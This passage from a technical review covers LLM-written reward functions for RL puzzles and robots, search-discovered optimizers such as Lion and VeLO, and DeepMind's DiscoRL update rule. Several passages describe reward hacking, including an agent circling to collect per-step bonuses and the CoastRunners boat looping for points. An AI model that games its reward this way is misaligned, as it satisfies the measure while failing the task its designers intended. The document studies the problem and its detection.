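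On the larger version of DoorKey, one draft from the model raised the average success rate from 2.3 to 58.3 percent, but some drafts solved the puzzle and others failed almost completely. To separate the effect of the reward function from chance in training, Wang and colleagues trained five reward functions with five random seeds each. They estimate that the choice of reward function explained 96 percent of the variation, with an uncertainty interval from 66 to 100 percent. For a simulated one-legged robot, the estimate was only 7 percent, so a better reward function may make little difference on tasks like that one.

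The drafts had two common faults. One was *reward flooding*, in which small bonuses at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 points for each forward move, and the agent learned to walk in circles, solving the puzzle about 5 percent of the time. The other was misunderstanding the environment's code, for example by using the wrong number for an action. This problem disappeared when the prompt documented every action and variable. Occasionally, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

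Wang and colleagues built a system that checks for these faults after a trial run of 500 episodes. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20 percent, the system warns the language model of possible reward hacking. If the reward is below 0.1 and the success rate below 10 percent, it warns that the bonuses may be too weak. The model then revises its code, for up to three rounds.

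The table gives average success rates on DoorKey and KeyCorridor, a similar puzzle set along a corridor.

| Source of the reward | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No added bonuses | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| One draft by the model | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised using only numerical results | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised using results and a list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised using results, the list and automatic warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
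| Written by people | 100.0% | 29.2% |

Much of the improvement came from the fixed list of common faults, which is easy to add to a prompt. The further gain from the warnings could be due to chance. In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues tried three models on both puzzles, giving each model the list and full documentation before its first draft. Revision brought no statistically reliable gain in any of the six cases.

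They also compared diagnosis with a small search in the style of Eureka, with the same budget of four model calls and 4,500 training episodes for each method. The search tested two drafts, kept the better one and tested two revisions of it, using only numerical results as feedback. It averaged 98.4 percent on DoorKey, compared with 94.6 percent for diagnosis, and 61.7 percent on KeyCorridor, compared with 46.5 percent. With ten runs per method, neither difference is conclusive. The test is also weak evidence about Eureka itself, which tries 80 candidates in a single search. Still, at this small scale there is no sign that telling the model what went wrong works better than trying another draft and keeping the best.

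Diagnosis can also do harm when its signals don't fit the task. The simulated running and hopping tasks have no point at which the robot succeeds, so the success rate was always zero while rewards were in the thousands. The system therefore warned of reward hacking in every round, and the model removed useful parts of the reward. On the hopping task, using the whole budget to train longer with the standard reward gave a score of 882, compared with 525 for the reward revised after diagnosis.

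### Without a hand-made fitness function

Eureka, DrEureka and the puzzle experiments all rely on people to define success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* introduces LEARN-Opt, a system that tries to remove this requirement. A person describes the robot and the task in words. Language models then devise ways to measure performance, write them as code and build three separate judges. Each judge ranks the candidate rewards by its own measure, and a majority vote picks the winner.

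The experiments tested LEARN-Opt on five simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and opening a cabinet, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Over ten runs, its final rewards did worse on average than the simulator's default reward on every task. Eureka, which had human-written measures to guide it, also did worse than the default on all five. The best of LEARN-Opt's ten runs beat the default on three tasks, and on the cabinet task it clearly beat Eureka too.

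That result still depended partly on people, because the comparison used human-written measures to find the best of the ten runs. Someone using LEARN-Opt without such measures would have ten reward functions, most of them probably worse than the default, and no tested way to tell which one to keep.

### From reward code to reward models

Machine-written reward code has not become the normal way to train robots in the real world. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) reports that people typically still label each attempt by hand or tune a reward function through trial and error. Many researchers are now trying to replace both methods with *vision-language models*, which take images or video along with text as input. Given a video of the robot and its instruction, such a model returns a score. It needs no simulator or list of variables, so it can judge tasks whose success is hard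 to define in code, such as folding a towel properly.

The scores are not yet very accurate. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 videos of real robots, comparing the models' scores with human-checked ones on a scale from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete success). GPT-5 was off by 0.81 points on average, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, by 0.91. Newer models have since replaced both. RoboReward 8B, which Lee and colleagues trained for this purpose, was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.67. Its training data included successful videos paired with the wrong instruction, to provide examples of failure.

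These errors matter when a robot learns from the scores. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm to open a drawer and to move a toy monkey onto a towel, then counted successes in 20 trials of each task. When a person gave the rewards, the arm succeeded in 90 percent of drawer trials and 75 percent of monkey trials. The figures were 80 and 50 percent with RoboReward 8B, and 45 and 10 percent with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

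Replacing code with a model also makes the reward much harder to inspect. Anyone who can read Python can see that GPT-4's reward for the Go1 falls to zero when a joint passes its limit, or that the version written without the safety instruction ignores height. RoboReward 8B has no code like this to read, so people have to compare its scores with human ones, preferably on the robot and task they plan to use, because accuracy can vary. GPT-5's average error, for example, was 0.28 points on one set of robot videos and 1.37 on another.

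## Lion and VeLO: two optimizers found by search

A reward function serves one task, but almost every neural network needs an optimizer, so an outer loop that found a better optimizer could speed up training in many fields. Researchers at Google found Lion by evolving short programs, and VeLO by training a neural network to act as the optimizer.

Lion and VeLO were both compared mainly with Adam, usually the AdamW version. AdamW adds *weight decay*, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step.

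### Evolving a program

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, represented optimizers as short programs. Each program receives the weights, the gradient and the current learning rate, and returns the change to the weights. It may also store two values per weight between steps, as Adam does, so no program in the search could need more memory than Adam. A program is a list of assignments, each of which applies one of 45 mathematical functions. Chen and colleagues left out loops and conditions because these brought no improvement in early tests.

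Good programs are very rare in this space. Chen and colleagues tried more than two million random ones on a small task, and the best was far worse than AdamW. They therefore started evolution from AdamW itself, with a population of 1,000 programs. In each cycle, the search picks two programs at random and copies the one with the higher fitness. It then inserts a line into the copy, deletes one, or alters a variable or constant. The changed copy replaces the oldest program in the population.

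To compute fitness, the evaluator trains a small model with the candidate and measures its accuracy on held-out data. For language models it measures *perplexity*, which is lower when the model predicts text better. One evaluation takes up to 20 minutes on a TPU, Google's accelerator chip. A quick check beforehand rejects programs that would crash and detects those that compute the same thing as an earlier program. About 89 percent of candidates were such repeats, so a search that generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs had to train models with only 20,000 to 30,000 of them. The whole effort, including several restarts, used about 3,000 TPU-days.

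Part of any improvement might have come from better constants in AdamW's existing formula. To test this, Chen and colleagues ran a search that could change only the constants, with four times as much compute as the full search. It still did clearly worse, so changes to the program's structure mattered.

### Selection on larger tasks

The search used small models, but the models people care about could take more than 10,000 times as much computation to train. Chen and colleagues often saw fitness keep rising on the small tasks while performance on a task about 500 times larger began to fall. They call this *meta-overfitting*, meaning that the search has started to favor optimizers that suit peculiarities of its small tasks. Half of 50 searches reached this point early, and those that reached it late tended to produce optimizers that worked better on the larger task.

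The remedy was to test programs on progressively larger tasks. Those that did well in the search went on to a task ten times larger, and only those that beat the baseline there went on to one a hundred times larger. This takes much less compute than running the search on large models, but an optimizer that is mediocre on small models and excellent on large ones would never reach the later tests.

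### Simplification by hand

By the end of a search, about 70 percent of the lines in a typical program had no effect on its output. Software removed these lines automatically, but the winning program still contained odd steps. For example, it took the arcsine of the gradient and computed a hyperbolic cosine that the next step overwrote without using it.

Chen and colleagues did the rest by hand. They deleted the hyperbolic cosine, then deleted the arcsine and a line that limited the gradient's size after checking that quality did not drop without them. Three other lines together computed m/√(m²) for a number m, which gives the sign of m (1 if m is positive, −1 if it is negative).

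The program also updated its memory in two stages, with the constants 0.899 and 1.109. Chen and colleagues rounded these to 0.9 and 1.1 and merged the stages into one, whose constant is their product, 0.99. Without rounding, the product is 0.997, so the evolved program's memory was about three times as long as the published Lion's.

### One step of Lion and one of Adam

For a weight w with gradient g, Lion computes

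c = 0.9·m + 0.1·g

w ← w − α·(sign(c) + λ·w)

m ← 0.99·m + 0.01·g

where m is the stored average of past gradients (the *momentum*), α is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. AdamW, leaving out small corrections, computes

m ← 0.9·m + 0.1·g

v ← 0.999·v + 0.001·g²

w ← w − α·(m/√v + λ·w)

Suppose w is 0.5, m is 0.02, and the gradients are typically about 0.05 in size, so v is 0.0025. A batch of data then produces an unusually large gradient of −0.3. Both optimizers first compute 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (−0.3) = −0.012. AdamW divides this by √v, which is now about 0.051, and gets −0.24. Lion takes the sign and gets −1.

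Lion's raw step is thus about four times as large, and it would be the same size if c were −0.0001. Because Lion moves every weight by the same amount however small c is, it needs a smaller learning rate, usually a tenth of AdamW's in the examples Chen and colleagues give. It also needs a larger weight decay to compensate for the smaller learning rate. With α = 0.001 and λ = 0.01 for AdamW, and α = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1 for Lion, the weight rises to 0.500231 under AdamW and to 0.500095 under Lion.

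Lion's two constants let it react strongly to the current gradient and still keep a long memory. Here, its stored momentum falls only from 0.02 to 0.0168, so if the following gradients return to 0.02, Lion immediately goes back to lowering the weight. AdamW, which has stored −0.012, keeps raising the weight for four more steps.

Sign-based optimizers already existed, including signSGD, whose designers wanted to reduce the data that machines exchange during training. The search added the separate constants. When Chen and colleagues used a single constant for both purposes, a small image model's accuracy fell from 79.5 percent to 78.2, below the 78.9 that AdamW reached. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a later evolutionary search that also arrived at sign-based updates, though it kept Adam's scaling. Its training runs lasted only 500 steps, so the result is weak evidence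 about longer runs.

Lion's clearest practical advantage is that it uses less memory. It stores one number per weight, while Adam stores two. One image model needed at least 16 TPUs with AdamW but only 8 with Lion.

### Lion's results and its use at Google

Chen and colleagues reported the largest gains on images. A standard vision model trained on the ImageNet collection reached 77.4 percent accuracy with Lion and 75.5 percent with AdamW. On a much larger collection, Lion matched AdamW's results with as little as a fifth of the compute. An image generator trained with Lion reached AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps.

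The results on language were less consistent. Lion was up to twice as fast on two fairly small text collections, and its advantage seemed to grow with the size of the model. But when Chen and colleagues trained models of up to 7.5 billion parameters (weights) on a much larger collection, perplexity was the same as with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. The models trained with Lion scored slightly better on a set of language tests, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity is arguably the more reliable measure. They also expect no benefit from Lion when each step uses a batch of fewer than 64 examples.

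According to the abstract, Google uses Lion in production systems, including the model that predicts whether people will click on search ads. The abstract gives no figures for what Google gained from using it.

### A theory found afterwards

The search selected Lion on its scores, without any proof that it would reach a good solution. Because the rule is so short, people could later work out some of its properties, including a limit on the size of the weights. The sign term is never larger than 1 in magnitude, while the weight decay term is λ·w. If a weight's magnitude exceeds 1/λ, the decay outweighs the sign term and every step shrinks the weight. With λ = 0.1, for instance, no weight can stay above 10 or below −10. Lion therefore searches for a low loss within the range of weights that λ allows.

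*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) analyses Lion-𝒦, a family of optimizers in which other functions can replace Lion's sign function. The proof deals with the limit of very small steps. Even in that limit, the quantity that the optimizer is meant to reduce can rise for a while, but the sum of that quantity and a term involving the momentum never rises. This sum is a *Lyapunov function*, which mathematicians use to show that a process settles down. The same analysis covers Muon, an optimizer designed by people.

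### Controlled comparisons

New optimizers often look better than they are because their designers tune them more carefully than the baseline. Many papers copied the settings for their baseline, AdamW, from the recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast for a language model with 100 million parameters, which is as large as the gain claimed for several new optimizers.

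Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW and Lion, and tuned each separately. They trained language models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the usual efficient amount of text, which is about 20 word fragments per parameter. They measured speed by how much text an optimizer needed to reach a given loss.

Lion was at most 5 percent slower than AdamW, but its disadvantage grew with model size. A fair test required tuning each optimizer separately, because Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1.

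*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov and colleagues, 2025) also favours other optimizers at larger scales. *OptiSelect* (2026) summarizes one of its findings as sign-based methods getting worse as models grow. Both comparisons conflict with the growing advantage that Chen and colleagues saw on their smaller text collections, but fit better with their large-scale experiment, where perplexity did not improve. Semenov and colleagues suggest that Lion might do better with a larger first constant, which would have to change during training.

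For language models, Lion trains about as fast as AdamW and uses less memory. The memory saving can be useful, but it is a much smaller benefit than the twofold speed-up in the original experiments.

### VeLO: a neural network as the optimizer

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) gave up a readable formula in *VeLO* because they wanted an optimizer that would work on any task without tuning.

The main difficulty is the amount of computation. An optimizer updates every weight at every step, so a network that runs separately for each weight has to be tiny. But a tiny network cannot hold good strategies for many different kinds of model. VeLO addresses this with a two-level design.

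The upper level works on *tensors*, the blocks of weights that make up a model, such as the weight matrix of one layer. For every tensor, VeLO runs a fairly large network with 512 units and a memory that lasts from step to step. A model with many millions of weights may have only a few hundred tensors, so this costs little. The inputs include:

- the mean and variance of the tensor's weights
- running averages of the gradients over short, medium and long periods, and of their squares
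- how much of the planned training remains
- whether the loss is falling, level or rising, over ten different periods.

The networks for different tensors also exchange a summary, so that each can take account of the rest of the model.

The lower level updates individual weights with a network of two layers of four units. The upper network generates this small network's weights by blending sets of weights from a learned collection, and it also outputs a step size for the tensor. The small network then takes a weight's gradient history as input and outputs the direction and size of the change. Every tensor can thus have its own update rule, which can change during training, while the calculation for each weight still takes little computation.

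### Meta-training by evolution strategies

VeLO's own weights came from training on a huge number of small learning problems. For each problem, a program picked a type of model, a dataset, a loss and a size at random. It sometimes also altered the problem, for example by lowering the numerical precision. VeLO then trained the model to the end, and VeLO's score was the model's final training loss.

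Calculating backwards through thousands of training steps is unreliable because a tiny change in VeLO's weights can completely change how a training run unfolds. Metz and colleagues therefore used *evolution strategies*, which improve a network by testing noisy copies of it. Averaging the results over many copies smooths out these abrupt changes. The method also let them score VeLO on complete training runs instead of shortened ones.

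Meta-training VeLO took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 chips around the world. It used about 4,000 TPU-months, roughly 40 times as many chip-days as the search for Lion, though the chips may not be directly comparable.

Experiments showed that VeLO had learned to start with small steps, enlarge them quickly and then gradually reduce them, a pattern that engineers usually program by hand. Step sizes for different tensors could differ by a factor of a million. VeLO produces a sharp fall in loss near the end of a run, and this fall came later when the optimizer was set for a longer run. In extreme cases, the loss rose for part of the run, so someone watching it halfway through could easily conclude that training was failing.

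### What VeLO did well and where it failed

Metz and colleagues built VeLOdrome, a benchmark of 83 tasks that each take less than an hour on one chip. They measured how many steps Adam, with a tuned learning rate, would need to reach the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. VeLO was faster on all 83 tasks. It was more than four times as fast on about half of them and more than 16 times as fast on 14 percent. On over 85 percent of tasks, a single run with VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 runs of a stronger relative of Adam, each with different settings.

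These tasks resembled the ones VeLO had been trained on. Metz and colleagues also tested it on unfamiliar and much larger problems. VeLO fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters. An 8-billion-parameter language model did worse with VeLO than with Adafactor, even though Adafactor was untuned and VeLO had four times as much data per step. Smaller language models, with 100 million parameters, often became unstable until the team added weight decay, which brought back a setting for users to tune.

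VeLO's performance also declined as runs approached and passed 200,000 steps, the longest length used in its meta-training. It worked poorly when training continued past the planned end. If another optimizer had partly trained the model, the loss jumped as soon as VeLO took over.

VeLO's meta-training included no reinforcement learning, and VeLO did poorly at it. When VeLO was used with PPO, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk but collected much less reward than with Adam. When VeLO was used with evolution strategies, the robot learned only to stand still. Machine-discovered rules for reinforcement learning, such as DiscoRL, came later.

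### An independent re-evaluation

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO on four tasks from a public optimizer benchmark by MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium: predicting ad clicks, reconstructing medical scans, classifying images and predicting molecular properties. They compared VeLO with five standard optimizers at their default settings, so tuning gave the standard optimizers no advantage.

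The first dispute is whether VeLO really needs no tuning. A user must enter the number of steps the run will last. Rezk and colleagues tried both the full number of steps that fit in the time limit and 75 percent of it. VeLO reached the target training loss on the ad task only with the shorter setting, and on the molecule task only with the full one. Adam also needs the run length if its learning rate follows a schedule, so this requirement is not unusual. But the ad result shows that the true length can be the wrong choice, and users can only find that out by trying.

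VeLO also did not consistently produce better models. On images, its training loss was more than twice Adam's (0.105 against 0.047), but its loss on new images was the lowest (1.50, with the next best at 1.63). On molecules, it had the lowest training loss but the highest loss on new data. In the tests by Metz and colleagues, the molecule task had been the only one of six on which VeLO did worse than a tuned Adam. The default settings in the later study may have weakened Adam's performance.

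Rezk and colleagues scored speed on a scale where an optimizer gets 1 if it reaches the target first on every task and 0 if it never comes close. The table shows the scores for targets on the training data and on new data. "Time" includes the extra computation VeLO needs for each step.

| Optimizer | Training data, by time | Training data, by steps | New data, by time | New data, by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
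| Adam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, shorter setting | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Adam was clearly faster than VeLO at reducing the training loss, which was VeLO's objective during meta-training. But VeLO had the best scores on new data, which is what users usually care about. Rezk and colleagues think this is partly accidental, because several of the tasks are prone to overfitting, and an optimizer that fits the training data less well can then score better on new data. That explanation is plausible, though they did not test it separately. Four tasks are also too few to establish a general ranking. The results are strong evidence against the claim that VeLO trains faster everywhere, but weaker evidence against the idea that it can be useful.

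Metz and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They had already acknowledged in their paper that the MLCommons tasks were much larger than those used to train VeLO, and they had compared VeLO only with Adam on the MLCommons tasks. The remaining dispute is over how far a result on VeLOdrome applies to other work. Meta-training on this scale is worthwhile only if many people can use the optimizer on their own problems.

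### Celo and cheaper meta-training

If VeLO's weakness is meta-generalization, one answer is to meta-train on more and larger tasks, but few organizations could afford even the original 4,000 TPU-months. In *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) instead kept a small, fixed set of tasks and changed the optimizer's design and training. They presented the resulting system at ICLR 2026 under the title *Celo*. Its meta-training took 24 hours on one graphics chip.

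Celo is simpler than VeLO. One network takes the loss and the progress of training as input and outputs a single step size for the whole model. A second, small network computes the change to each weight, using the same rule for all tensors. Moudgil and colleagues train the small network first, then freeze it and train the network that sets the step size. Training both together led to meta-overfitting.

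Celo's meta-training also gets more variety out of a few tasks by rescaling the model's weights. It picks a random number τ, stores the weights divided by τ, and multiplies them by τ whenever the model uses them. The model's initial outputs stay the same, but it responds differently to training. With τ = 10, a change of 0.001 in a stored weight changes the working weight by 0.01. The optimizer is therefore meta-trained on models that react much more strongly or weakly to its steps. VeLO's meta-training included similar alterations, but Celo relies on them more heavily because it has so few tasks.

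Moudgil and colleagues report that Celo outperformed VeLO and 15 tuned, hand-designed optimizers on a varied set of tasks unlike those in its training. Their experiments removing one ingredient at a time indicated that each was important for this result. VeLO used about 100,000 times as many chip-hours, so much of that computation was apparently unnecessary for generalizing to tasks of this kind. These results don't establish whether Celo would remain stable in a long run on a model with billions of parameters, where VeLO broke down and where a faster optimizer would save the most money.

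### What people use for large models

AdamW remains the default for training large language models, according to *OptiSelect*. Wen and colleagues looked at reports on large models, including those from DeepSeek, and found that the newer optimizers were not widely used. The notable exception was Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained with MuonClip, a variant of Muon.

Lion makes every entry of an update equal in size, and Muon similarly evens out the strength of an update across the directions of a whole weight matrix. It adds up recent gradients and then applies five rounds of matrix multiplication. If the accumulated gradient has a strength of 4 in one direction and 0.1 in another, both end up near 1, which keeps a few directions from dominating the update. Muon handles only some of a model's parameters, and AdamW trains the rest in the experiments of *The Ephemeral Cost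 of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026).

Even Muon's advantage may be modest. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, the best optimizers of this type were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Extending the trend, they predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. That prediction rests on 16 smaller runs, and Moonshot's choice of a Muon variant for a far larger model is some reason to doubt it. Semenov and colleagues found that the basic version of Muon did poorly with small batches and that adding weight decay solved the problem.

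The success of Muon also shows how much a search depends on the choices people make beforehand. Wen and colleagues found that the fastest optimizers they tested all treat weights as matrices, an approach they trace to earlier methods such as Shampoo. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search for Lion lacked the functions needed to build methods like Shampoo and was biased towards optimizers resembling familiar ones. The evolutionary search could improve on AdamW's formula, but it was largely unable to find the most promising alternatives.

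Learned optimizers such as VeLO have further disadvantages. VeLO stores at least four numbers per weight, compared with two for Adam and one for Lion, and each step takes longer. It also works badly on partly trained models, which makes it a poor fit for language models, since developers usually train them in several stages. When VeLO goes wrong, its users cannot fix a line of code, as they could with Lion. They have to add a separate mechanism, as Metz and colleagues did with weight decay, or repeat the meta-training.

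Failure is also expensive. Wen and colleagues note that the main training run accounted for more than 95 percent of DeepSeek-V3's training cost. For a run like that, a well-understood optimizer that is 10 percent slower can easily be a better choice than a learned one that might become unstable after several weeks.

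## DiscoRL: a reinforcement-learning update rule discovered by machine

VeLO did poorly at reinforcement learning, and even a perfect optimizer would handle only the last step, turning a gradient into a parameter update. The gradient comes from a loss, and in reinforcement learning the update rule has to supply that loss. People wrote PPO's update rule by hand. Google DeepMind's DiscoRL replaces the hand-written rule with a neural network, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues trained on the experience of many agents playing video games (*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, *Nature*, 2025).

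### The 2020 precursor

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) had already tried the idea on a small scale with a system called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). Earlier systems learned how to change the policy but kept a conventional critic, which predicts future reward. LPG's agent instead outputs 30 numbers for each situation, and the learned rule determines both what these numbers come to mean and how they affect the policy. LPG's meta-training used only toy tasks, such as collecting objects on a small grid. Even so, a small network could calculate expected future reward from the 30 numbers almost as accurately as a standard method could, which showed that they held much the same information as a critic. A variant of LPG that kept the conventional critic did much worse. LPG also worked on Atari video games, which were not part of its meta-training. It beat human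 scores on 14 of them but did worse overall than A2C, an older hand-designed algorithm.

### What the agent outputs

A DiscoRL agent is a neural network that takes in an observation s, such as a game screen. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* article, lists five outputs:

- π(s), the policy, which gives each action a probability
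- y(s), a vector of predictions about the situation
- z(s, a), a vector of predictions about taking action a in that situation
- q(s, a), the total reward to expect after action a
- p(s, a), an auxiliary prediction of the policy.

The discovery process, rather than a person, determines what y and z predict. They start out as arbitrary numbers and can become predictions of anything that helps agents learn.

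The value q has its usual meaning in DiscoRL, whereas LPG had to discover something like a value, so in one respect DiscoRL discovers less. But because q already covers expected reward, y and z can hold other information.

### From experience to targets

The update rule is a second network, the *meta-network*. Its input is a short stretch of an agent's experience: the agent's outputs at each step, the rewards, and whether the episode ended. It processes the stretch backwards with an LSTM, a type of network with a memory. Suppose an agent opens a door and collects a reward ten steps later. The LSTM processes the reward first, so when it reaches the door it can set a target that makes opening the door more likely.

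The meta-network outputs a target for the policy, π̂, and targets for the two open-ended predictions, ŷ and ẑ. The agent then changes its weights θ by gradient descent to reduce the loss

L(θ) = E[ D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux ]

where E is the average over the experience. D measures how far an output is from its target, using a form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P, Q) = Σ P·log(P/Q). Suppose the policy gives "left" and "right" a probability of 50 percent each, and the meta-network's target is 80 and 20 percent. The policy term is then 0.19. When the policy has moved to 60 and 40 percent, the term is down to 0.09, and it reaches zero at 80 and 20.

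LPG's π̂ was a single number that set how strongly to raise or lower the probability of the action the agent had just taken, whereas DiscoRL's target covers every action at once.

The last term, L_aux, trains q and p, and people designed it. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, gives the formula for the value part:

L_q = −c · Σ wⱼ log bⱼ

The agent spreads its estimate of q over 601 bins, numbered from −300 to 300. Here bⱼ is the probability it gives to bin j, wⱼ is the target for that bin, and c is the weight of this term in the total loss. The bins use a compressed scale on which a value of 100 becomes 9.15 and 1,000 becomes 31.6, so one set of bins can serve games with very different scores. For a value of 100, the target is 0.85 on bin 9 and 0.15 on bin 10. The target value comes from Retrace, a hand-designed formula.

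The meta-network receives only the agent's outputs, the rewards and the episode endings, not the game screen. The same rule can therefore train agents in environments that look nothing alike.

### The meta-gradient

The meta-network starts with random weights, so its targets are useless at first. Gaspard (2026) independently reran the discovery procedure on a small scale in *GREMLIN* and found that agents trained with such a network on artificial games did about as well as random play.

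To improve the meta-network, Oh and colleagues ran a large population of agents, each in its own environment, with every agent using the same meta-network. The meta-gradient shows how each weight of that network affected the reward that the agents collected after some updates:

∇_η J(η) ≈ E[ (∇_η θ)(∇_θ J(θ)) ]

Here η is the meta-network's weights and J is the total reward. The first factor is the effect of the meta-network's weights on the agent's weights, and the second is the effect of the agent's weights on the reward. Suppose that raising one of the meta-network's weights by 0.01 makes one of the agent's weights 0.002 higher after the updates, and that this increase earns the agent one more point per game. Gradient ascent then raises that meta-network weight. The full calculation sums these effects over all the agent's weights and averages the result over the population.

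An agent starts again from scratch when its "lifetime" ends, after 20 to 200 million steps in DiscoRL, according to Gaspard. The rule therefore has to work for new agents as well as experienced ones. But each meta-gradient calculation covers only a limited window of updates, as is usual for this method.

Meta-training can also be unstable. In their 2020 work, Oh and colleagues found that it tended to become very unstable unless they penalized both overconfident predictions and overly large updates, and also adjusted the learning rate separately for each environment.

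Both loops use the reward built into the games, so an agent that circled in a lagoon for points, as one did in CoastRunners, would count as a success in both. Eureka, by contrast, had a separate fitness function.

### The Atari score

Oh and colleagues first ran the process on the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark and named the resulting rule Disco57. New agents trained with Disco57 achieved an *interquartile mean* score of 13.86.

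This figure is calculated from human-normalized scores, which set random play at 0 and a human player at 1 in each game. An agent that scores 2 has gained twice as much over random play as the human did. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. If eight games gave 0.2, 0.9, 2, 5, 9, 14, 60 and 400, the interquartile mean would be 7.5, the average of 2, 5, 9 and 14. The ordinary mean would be about 61, mainly because of the last game.

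In the middle half of the scores, Disco57's agents gained on average almost 14 times as much over random play as the human did. The measure doesn't cover the games where they did worst. According to *Paper Notes*, Disco57's result was better than that of any previously published hand-designed rule. Disco57 also took less computing time than MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan.

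### Which tests were unseen

The discovery process used all 57 Atari games, so 13.86 is the rule's result when training new agents on those same games. Such results can fail to carry over to new tasks. LPG, for example, outperformed A2C on most of the toy tasks from its meta-training but fell behind A2C on Atari.

Results in environments that were not used to discover the rule are better evidence of meta-generalization. These environments are "unseen" only in that sense, because agents still learned each one from scratch.

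Oh and colleagues produced a second rule, Disco103, by adding two benchmarks to the discovery process: ProcGen, a set of games with program-generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. The table combines their account of which environments were used to discover each rule with the results in *Paper Notes*.

| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Seen: 13.86 | Seen: about the same |
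| ProcGen | Unseen: beat published methods | Seen: better than Disco57 |
| DMLab-30 | Unseen | Seen: better than Disco57 |
| Crafter, a survival game | Unseen: competitive | Unseen: human level |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Unseen: third on a 2021 competition's leaderboard | Unseen: better than Disco57 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Unseen | Unseen: close to MuZero |

Disco57's result on ProcGen is strong evidence that the rule is useful outside Atari. Its NetHack result is also notable because the agents had no hand-made subtasks or extra rewards. For Disco103, only the last three rows are tests on unseen environments. Its improvement on ProcGen and DMLab-30 could come from training on them.

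Disco103 did better than Disco57 on all three benchmarks that neither had seen, and Oh and colleagues attribute such gains to more numerous, varied and complex environments. But discovering Disco103 also used nearly twice as much computation, about 123,000 core-hours on Google's TPUv3 chips (2,048 cores for 60 hours), compared with about 66,000 for Disco57 (1,024 cores for 64 hours). Comparing the two rules therefore can't show how much of the gain came from variety alone. The 2020 work gives some independent support for variety, since LPG did better on Atari as the number of toy environments grew. Certain tasks also helped more than others, especially chains of choices in which the first action determined a reward at the end.

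The best Atari rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, which *Paper Notes* equates to three ordinary training experiments on each game. That is a small effort compared with years of research by people, but the count covers only the discovery run, not the work of developing the method. The run also took about 34 billion steps in total, which few academic groups could afford.

### What probing found

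Oh and colleagues studied what the predictions y and z had learned to represent. Some rose sharply before important events, such as large rewards. They also held information about the future *entropy* of the policy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the actions. The predictions depended on different parts of the game screen than the policy and the value q did, which suggests that they aren't just copies of either.

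In a further test, changing the agent's predictions for later moments strongly changed the targets for the current one. The rule therefore uses *bootstrapping*, which means basing the target for one moment partly on predictions for later moments. Hand-designed algorithms do this with values. If a chess position usually leads to one that the critic rates highly, the critic learns to rate the first position highly too. DiscoRL does it with y and z, although nobody programmed it to.

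Even with these tests, there is still no account of what each prediction means or how the meta-network combines them into a target. Information about future entropy might help the rule take larger steps where an agent is about to become more certain, for example, but finding that information in y and z doesn't show what the meta-network does with it. With PPO, a reader can work out from the formula that if an action's probability started at 10 percent, raising it past 12 percent no longer improves the objective. A reader can't do the same calculation for DiscoRL because its rule is a network. DiscoPOP, another machine-discovered learning rule, is code that a person can read.

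There is also no guarantee that the predictions converge. The standard hand-designed method for learning values has been proven to converge in simple settings, but Oh and colleagues noted in 2020 that LPG's predictions could in principle cycle or diverge. When they tested LPG from different random starting points, the predictions converged to almost the same values. This is reassuring for small grid worlds, but it doesn't prove that the predictions always converge.

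### A memory that lasts between updates

Oh and colleagues analysed Disco57. The version they released, Disco103, has a memory that carries over from one update to the next throughout an agent's lifetime. Luo called its use of this memory an "uninspected black box" and tested it by altering the memory while leaving the rest of the rule unchanged.

The main experiments used Catch, a small game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. Luo multiplied the rewards by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, which changes the size of the numbers the rule processes but not which behaviour is best. Disco103 trained good agents across the whole range with its memory working, but only for factors of 1 and above when Luo reset the memory to zero after every update. The memory therefore helps the rule adjust to very small rewards.

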